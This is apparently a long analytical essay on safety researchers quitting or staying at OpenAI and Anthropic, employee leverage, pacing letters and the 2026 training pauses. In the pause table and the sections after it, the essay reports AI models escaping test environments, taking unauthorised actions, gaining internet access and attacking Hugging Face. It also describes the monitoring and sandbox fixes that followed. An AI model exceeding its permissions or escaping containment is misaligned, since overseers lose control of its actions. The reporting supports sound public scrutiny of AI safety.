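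Anthropic also became another competitor in the development of frontier models. Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. He told New York Magazine that Anthropic relied on a story that it had to keep racing because OpenAI and China were irresponsible. His account appears in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese article that summarises the magazine's interviews with eight people who left AI companies. The industry as a whole lost no cautious researchers when they moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but anyone who hoped to slow frontier AI down now had one more company building it.

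### OpenAI's safety teams after 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, quit in April 2024. That August he estimated that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and only about 16 remained. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) lists those who left, including Leike, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo did not think they had coordinated. He described "people sort of individually giving up", as the ten do in the example.

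His count is one former employee's estimate, and he doesn't say how many left in protest. Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic, so its safety staff grew as OpenAI's shrank. Some who stayed at OpenAI moved to teams where they could continue similar projects.

Departures also encouraged other departures. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team preparing for AGI, left the company (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*), and OpenAI closed his team. Rosie Campbell resigned soon afterwards, citing "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture" in a farewell message quoted in Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*.

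OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team within days of its leaders' resignations in May 2024 and moved the work into its wider research. The press later reported that the team never received the computing power it was promised. The shortfall came before the resignations, so losing the team's leaders can't have caused it, though it may have contributed to their decision to leave.

The company also set up a safety and security committee that May, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. OpenAI disbanded a later team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026 after 16 months. Johannes Heidecke, who led the Safety Systems team, announced his departure in July 2026, and Gizmodo mocked the turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders. OpenAI merged safety into research, saying it wanted to give safety work a more direct role in decisions about models and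 launches.

Kokotajlo thought those who worked on long-term risks had lost influence, partly because communications and lobbying staff increasingly decided what researchers could publish. The engineer Mako quoted disagreed that OpenAI neglected safety, but he said its staff concentrated more on practical harms, such as hate speech and self-harm, than on theoretical threats to humanity. We would expect roughly this from the selection effect, but also from any company whose product had acquired hundreds of millions of users.

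This loss of influence may have caused the departures rather than resulted from them. Kokotajlo dated the decline to late 2023, before most of these people left, so we can't tell from later events how much the departures worsened it.

### Robinson resigns

David Robinson left OpenAI around the start of October 2026 after three and a half years. He had helped draft its framework for judging severe risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the company's habit of releasing systems and fixing problems as they appeared had become too dangerous. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations, where one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

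Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson wrote that he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change, but that the pace of work made this next to impossible. Someone who has to finish a safety report for every launch may not have time to object, even if their formal position allows them to.

Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and catching bad behaviour earlier in training. The Hungarian news site 444 noted that OpenAI had already cancelled the release of a new model and suspended training of its most advanced ones. Robinson's essay can't have caused either decision, because both came before it. The decisions also make it hard to argue that OpenAI had by then lost so many cautious people that it could no longer stop anything.

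Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company said that they had mishandled sensitive information and that it had not punished them for raising concerns. The three called the reasons pretexts and warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, OpenAI had three fewer outspoken safety researchers. Chloé Bakalar, reportedly its only dedicated ethicist, also left in 2026 after less than a year, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*.

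Aleksander Madry, who had once led OpenAI's team for assessing catastrophic risks, left the company in May 2026 to work on making AI more useful. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that he announced his return in October. He wrote that AI progress had entered a different regime and that safety now had to be a central priority. OpenAI's chief scientist had asked him back to advise on the pace of development. So the company can attract experienced people because the danger has grown, a possibility the example leaves out by assuming a fixed pool. None of these reports includes OpenAI's spending on safety before or after Robinson's departure.

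### What people achieve by staying

The three researchers OpenAI fired had achieved a good deal while they were inside. Zvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes an observer who called them central to three efforts:

- an employees' letter asking the American government to pace AI development;
- an investigation by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, into the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face;
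- a proposed standard, shared between companies, for keeping models' reasoning open to inspection.

This praise came from a sympathiser just after the firings, so it may be generous. But an outsider could hardly have arranged access to OpenAI's records or known which new designs might make its models harder to inspect.

Safety researchers inside a company can also work on its newest models. Goldman notes that some of the best methods for controlling today's models, including ways to stop them from writing malware, came from people worried about AGI. And an outspoken objector makes milder ones look reasonable. Drawing on his experience running internet forums, Yudkowsky suggests that a group should be slow to expel articulate dissenters, because once they are gone the next most critical member becomes the oddball.

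Critics of staying doubt that researchers who stay keep their independence for long. Kokotajlo told Goldman that majority opinion and staff incentives shape what seems reasonable at a company, so it is no surprise when staff conclude that humanity would be best off if their company won. He later called the underlying bargain a "moral debt", in which people gain power now by building a technology they consider dangerous and promise to do good with that power later. They can always put off repayment as long as competitors keep advancing.

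Staff who object may be heard politely without changing anything. In 不懂经's summary, Kokotajlo recalls that OpenAI's leaders were good at listening to everyone, saying they agreed and then doing nothing. When staff questioned the company's Pentagon contracts, Sam Altman, the chief executive, mentioned American military action in Iran and Venezuela and told them, "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to The Decoder. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, wrote when he left in early 2026 that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions".

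A cautious person's presence can also make a project look more responsible than it is. Luke Burgis, a Catholic writer, turned down an invitation to Anthropic's confidential meetings with religious thinkers because he suspected the company wanted moral credibility for a direction it had already chosen. The organisers of the Star Wars pledge made much the same argument about professors. The argument is stronger for someone who writes a company's safety reports, because the public reads those reports as evidence of care.

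Safety work can also speed up AI development. Christiano and others developed a method for training models on people's judgements of the models' answers, partly as alignment research. OpenAI later used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race. Defenders of the safety researchers reply with the same replacement excuse, that somebody else would soon have found the method anyway.

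### What people achieve by leaving

People who leave can speak more freely, but until May 2024 departing OpenAI staff had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the press exposed the agreements, OpenAI dropped the condition, and he kept the shares. This is the clearest change of company policy to come out of the 2024 departures, and it meant that later leavers could criticise OpenAI without risking their shares.

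The following month, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a joint letter about the dangers of AI (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). The OpenAI signatories who still worked there stayed anonymous, while most of those who had left gave their names, which lent the letter credibility that current staff could not safely provide.

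Some researchers who left built organisations that now check the companies. Christiano's centre started the project that became METR, under Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI. Brundage founded an auditing body, AVERI, because he didn't want companies to audit themselves. By October 2026 Anthropic had agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", though not to the designs of its models, and OpenAI had run a pilot with METR and Redwood staff inside the company, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI redacted some of what METR could publish. Outside auditors still need someone inside a company to give them access, and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings to cut it off.

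Former employees also have influence with legislators. In August 2024 Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former employee, wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models, that OpenAI's complaints about it did not seem to be "in good faith". The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. Two years later, Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew lawmakers' attention, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a radio interview, Robinson urged the government to require back-up protections like those at airports (WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026)). Former employees' influence probably fades as each new model makes their inside knowledge more out of date.

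In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin recommends that staff object loudly and sometimes quit in public. He argues that companies give way partly because they fear losing the people they need. Hirschman made the same point when he argued that voice needs the possibility of exit. It also means that people who would never leave have less influence inside than they may think.

### Do public resignations show what staff think?

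Vinay Prasad, an oncologist who has written about the warnings, objects that resignations are a biased sample. The most worried employees are the most likely to quit, and the press covers them because they are worried. He isn't surprised that a couple of dozen people have quit over such worries in three years, and asks what the average employee believes.

He is right that we can't answer that from a list of resignations. But worried people have also stayed. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10 per cent. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, posted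 that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast (Slashdot, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026).

Wang was one of 1,386 people who signed the letter about pacing AI, and she guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier companies. If so, the people who want a slower pace far outnumber those who have resigned. But signatures are also a biased sample, and someone who wants the government to slow every company down may still oppose a delay at their own.

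The statements from Anthropic suggest that the people who leave may be no more worried than those who stay. Hubinger and Marks are about as frightened as many people who have quit, but they think they should keep working at Anthropic. If that is typical, a survey only about the danger would show no evaporative cooling, even if everyone who would vote for a delay had left.

To settle the matter, someone independent would have to ask all the staff the same questions every six months, including whether they would back a delay at their own company, and match the answers confidentially to who later left and who joined. The change in the number of people who would back a delay is then

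supporters who joined − supporters who left + people who changed their minds while staying.

In the example, this is 1 − 10 + 0 = −9. A company where nine people had gradually adjusted their views to fit in would show the same fall, 0 − 0 − 9 = −9. Only records that follow individuals can distinguish the two cases. The survey would also need a high response rate and answers from people who left without making a statement, since they may have been no more worried than those who stayed. Figures for each safety team's headcount and computing power before and after the departures would show whether the company had replaced the work as well as the people.

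## Collective leverage at frontier AI companies since November 2023

In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees said they might leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. It was the largest threat of mass resignation in the AI industry, and it succeeded in two days. No group of AI workers has had as much power since, but the employees used it to bring back an executive rather than to restrain a technology.

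### Five days at OpenAI

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI's business, and its first duty was to the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. Investors came second. The dispute ran from a Friday to the following Tuesday:

- Friday 17 November: Four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Three senior researchers followed him, including Jakub Pachocki. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.
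- Saturday 18 November: Investors and managers pressed the board to change its mind. A planned sale of employees' shares, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion, was now in doubt.
- Sunday 19 November: Altman came to the office to negotiate, but the talks failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, an outsider, to run the company. Just before midnight in California, Microsoft's Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there.
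- Monday 20 November: Staff published a letter saying they might join Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. It said Microsoft had promised a job to every employee. More than 500 people had signed by the morning, and over 700 eventually did.
- Tuesday 21 November: Microsoft's chief technology officer said publicly that it would match their pay. Late that night, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed.

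Signing the letter did not always mean supporting Altman. Murati and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors, both signed it, although Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025) and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) describe how they had taken complaints about him to the board. Sutskever testified in 2025, for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had not expected staff to feel strongly either way about the dismissal.

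Business Insider reported in December 2023 that long-serving employees with large equity stakes had drafted the letter and phoned colleagues late on Sunday night to urge them to sign. Some colleagues felt pressured to sign, and many did not want to work for Microsoft. Helen Toner, another of the four directors, said on a podcast in May 2024 that staff had heard the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned immediately, and that some feared retaliation if they opposed him. Toner lost the dispute, so she had a motive to doubt the signatories' enthusiasm, but the Business Insider account is consistent with hers.

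Nobody knows how many of the signatories would have left. Even if only a third had, OpenAI would have lost over 230 people in a week, so the board couldn't safely find out. Leaving would have been unusually easy. Microsoft was offering work with the same colleagues under the same boss, and it already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Everyone could see hundreds of other names on the letter, so nobody had to fear leaving alone. Staff also had money at stake, since the share sale valued OpenAI at about three times what it had been worth early that year, and the buyers were unlikely to go ahead if the company fell apart. The buyers completed the purchase in early 2024, after Altman's return.

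The directors could also meet the demand without spending anything, and Microsoft and the other investors wanted it too. If employees had asked the same board to stop training a model, those investors would have opposed them, and the employees would have risked the value of their own shares instead of protecting it.

According to the letter, the directors had said that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. If they believed that, the loss of the business would not have swayed them. But the staff would have built the same kind of systems at Microsoft, with no non-profit board above them, so a director who wanted more caution had little to gain by letting them leave. In that sense, the threat worked partly because refusal would have moved the work elsewhere.

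### What it costs to leave, and to talk

Staff who want their company to slow down usually have a financial incentive not to push for it. AI companies pay largely in shares that vest over several years, so employees who leave early lose the shares they haven't yet earned. Suppose a researcher receives $2 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, and the company's value then rises fivefold. After two years she has earned shares worth $5 million and would give up another $5 million by resigning. The rise means she would lose more by leaving, but it also gives her more to live on if she does.

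Staff leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that they also could not tell anyone they had made this promise. OpenAI also controlled who took part in its share sales, so a critic who kept their shares might be unable to sell them. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the clause that let the company cancel earned shares. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI such powers and had Altman's signature on them. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and released most of them from the promise.

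Press exposure won this concession from OpenAI without a strike or a mass resignation. OpenAI also gave up little, since it said it had never taken anyone's vested shares.

Duties of confidentiality remained. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the joint letter that 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in June 2024, pointed out that whistleblower law mainly protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they worried about broke no law. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

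- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics through their vested shares;
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- to let staff criticise the company openly about risks, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

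The last is the most demanding, because it would let employees judge for themselves when the internal process has failed. California adopted part of this programme in SB 53, a 2025 law that protects some staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or inside the company. The law covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents, so a researcher who improves models but has no safety duties may fall outside it. It doesn't give anyone a general right to go to the press.

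### When a company makes the replaceability argument

Staff who accept these costs still face the objection that a rival will carry on. Anthropic has made the same argument against pausing its own work. In September 2023 it promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new version, it would consider a delay if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

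Anthropic's policy applies the replacement excuse to a company instead of a researcher. It also argues that if careful developers stop, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, which is closer to the case of George, whose job would go to a more zealous rival if he refused it. Anthropic's position therefore rests on the factual claims that rivals would soon catch up and that they would do the work less safely.

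Four months later Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown but, as The Next Web noted, did not pause on its own. A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, pointed out that Anthropic would slow down only if every frontier competitor verifiably did the same. One unwilling rival would release it from such a pledge. If every company sets the same condition and none can check the others, they may all continue even if each would prefer to stop.

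The replaceability argument is weaker for a company than for a single researcher, because only a handful of frontier developers exist and all of them would notice if one paused. Amodei believes that these companies imitate each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Once a few had done so, he writes, the other companies almost always became much more interested in that practice. If he is right, people who decline a job can gain some leverage over that employer by saying why.

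Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that candidates may name whatever practice they think will please Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what recruits want. A pause is also harder to copy than a safety practice, because a company that pauses may lose customers to those that don't.

### A letter that the executives signed

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that year's most widely signed employee statement, asked the US government to solve this problem. It warns that companies may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the United States to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way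 to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the statement had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, the day it came out. The statement's own page later listed 1,171.

The signatories don't threaten to refuse any work. A threat would have been awkward because they include Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who help lead the companies that a strike would target. The statement also accepts that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If so, a strike at one company would mostly help the others. The statement was aimed at the government, which doesn't depend on the signatories' labour in the way their employers do. Many of them would probably not have signed a threat.

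John Schulman, now at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed to help establish "common knowledge" that companies may need a way to coordinate. Common knowledge matters if people hold back because they think they are alone, as participants in the mouse experiments did when they expected others to take the money. But the signatures show only how many people want the option of slowing down, not how many would stop work to get it.

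In November, OpenAI published figures on its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and proposed using improvements in it to track the pace of development, according to Zvi's *AI #196*. A pacing agreement would need a measure like this, though it is unclear whether the letter prompted the proposal.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon addressed the replacement excuse when he left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He ended his posts, which Yeniçağ printed in Turkish in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, by asking researchers whether they should put their heads down and tell themselves "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to demand different conditions. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies, but less hopeful about avoiding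 a global race.

The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that Coxon's thread drew more than 115 million views. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have started to vest. Giving them up made it harder to dismiss him as advertising his employer. He still owned shares in OpenAI, a competitor, and by November he had pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

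Coxon said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep ahead. His point was about incentives, and *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he told Axios, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His resignation therefore disclosed less than its audience might suggest, since many of his colleagues had already described this danger. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

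Colleagues mostly reacted by talking to one another. A New York Times report carried by The Irish Times quotes an Anthropic employee who wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public". Six people told the paper that some AI workers were now urging top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. Two days after the resignation, Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how to use their leverage there. The report doesn't give the coalition's size or describe any work its members have refused.

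Executives responded within the week. Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. That Saturday, Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it.

Coxon was not responsible for all of this. Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown in June, and Amodei had signed the July letter. Pachocki, who had returned to OpenAI with Altman in 2023 and become its chief scientist, called for one on the Sunday before Coxon resigned, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. The resignation may have hurried the executives' statements, and it gave them a larger audience. But Altman's offer still depended on his rivals, and the Times report says both companies also feared that agreeing with each other to slow down could break competition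 law.

A few days later Altman ruled out listing OpenAI's shares in 2026, citing safety concerns. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) credits Coxon's posts in its headline, but its text leaves open whether he caused the delay or only led OpenAI to announce an already planned delay sooner. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing in November.

### Did staff pressure cause the pauses?

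OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their work four times between August and the end of 2026.

| When | What the company held back | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: some frontier training, for about two weeks | A model had escaped its test environment |
| August | Anthropic: some training, and new product features | Claude had taken unauthorised actions |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
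| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment, not an incident |

The incidents can explain the first three without any pressure from staff. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the first, which came three weeks before Coxon resigned, to the model's escape. The repairs also closely match the incidents. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI added monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in time. Anthropic blocked most traffic from its computing clusters to the outside internet by default. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work until they met set criteria for returning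 to their old jobs.

Although OpenAI's September pause began less than two weeks after Coxon's posts, it started with a particular security failure and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it resumed training after fixing the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in an earlier review and had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

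Staff may still have made the pauses longer or easier to order. A pause is easier to order when the people who have to stop their projects agree with it. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that development was too fast. The same incidents alarmed both staff and managers, so it is hard to say how much one group influenced the other.

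#### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay to its next model is the best candidate for an effect of staff pressure, because the company said no incident had caused it. Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The decision came before his November essay. Anthropic had already said in its share prospectus of 26 October that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month (Tech Trenches, *Same Song, New Ticker*).

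That wording is consistent with a decision made in the weeks after Anthropic's staff urged their executives to pause, but also with an earlier one. Anthropic had other reasons to be careful, such as Amodei's own public call for slower progress. In its explanations, Anthropic has not mentioned a threat by staff to withhold work. Without records of what managers feared, there is no good reason to conclude that staff did more than contribute to the decision.

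The delay may also set the frontier back by less than six weeks. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a leader's delay holds back the frontier only until its nearest rival catches up, so if a rival was already level with Anthropic, the frontier might not be delayed at all. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller experiments continued, which will recover some of the lost time, though Anthropic said it would extend the delay if security was not good enough by January.

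Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule and can't check the new one. But the author believes something did move, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also told investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, which a company trying to sell shares would have little reason to invent.

Anthropic used the delay to reassign dozens of engineers, who had been improving its models' abilities, to work such as security and monitoring. It was transferring more than 100 others. A successful partial refusal would have a similar effect, since people would stop advancing the technology for a while and do protective work instead, but here the company decides when they go back.

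#### What staff still wanted in December

Arguments inside the companies continued after they made concessions. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described debates over whether to release the newest models or train new ones at all. Some employees feared their executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, while Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The sources are anonymous, so their number doesn't show how widespread these views are.

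In Washington, the report drew more attention to staff at AI companies. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Six days later, Amodei proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, outside evaluators and limits on the speed of development. Within hours, Altman and Brockman published a proposal for flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI systems could become.

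Neither executive offered the general pause that some of their staff wanted. Amodei called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and the benefits are great, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues instead for pausing AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement, and resuming only if China seemed determined to keep racing. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to make very capable systems safe. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, which would make a slowdown in one country too short.

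### Will automation end researchers' leverage?

Lovely argued in May 2026 that AI workers should use their power soon, because companies that automate AI research will be able to replace their most expensive employees with computer chips. Anthropic's figures suggest this has begun. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In September, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February.

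Anthropic reported these numbers about its own product. It used its own models to rate how much of the work they led, and people still supervised that work. The share of code that an AI writes is also weak evidence of who decided what the code should do. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed to have built an automated research "intern" that can do tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, though people still set the priorities. Help Net Security noted that more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

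Partial automation can make the remaining people harder to replace. Anthropic acknowledges Amdahl's law in its June paper, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. Under this law, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. If improving a model takes 80 days of programming and 20 days of deciding what to try and judging the results, and AI cuts the programming to 4 days, the total falls from 100 days to 24. Deciding and judging then take up 20 of those 24 days.

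If the people who make the judgements refuse and their substitutes take twice as long, the project takes 20 days longer, whether or not the programming is automated. That delay lengthens the project by a fifth without automation and by 83 per cent with it. A rival with the same AI tools would also get through about four times as much in those 20 days as it could before automation. The programmers have lost nearly all their leverage. Before automation, substitutes who took twice as long would have added 80 days, but AI now does most of the programming whether the programmers refuse or not.

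Lovely's claim is therefore probably right for people who mainly write code, and the leverage of some of them may already have peaked. The claim is less clearly right for people who choose the experiments and decide whether to trust the results. Their leverage could keep growing until AI does that work too, and limits on automated research could also prolong it. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. During the wait, a company still depends on its people and its older models.

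Even after employees become easy to replace, they may still have influence by warning others about dangers, since they don't need to be indispensable to do that. If companies keep their most capable models to themselves, as some of Mills's sources suggest they might, staff will know far more about the dangers than anyone outside. Limits on what employees may disclose would then matter more than their pay.

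Fewer people would then have the power to withhold labour. A small group can agree on a demand more easily than 700 people can, but an employer can also afford to offer each member much more to stay. Many in the group would be senior researchers with large shareholdings, and some, like Pachocki and Kaplan, already help run the companies.
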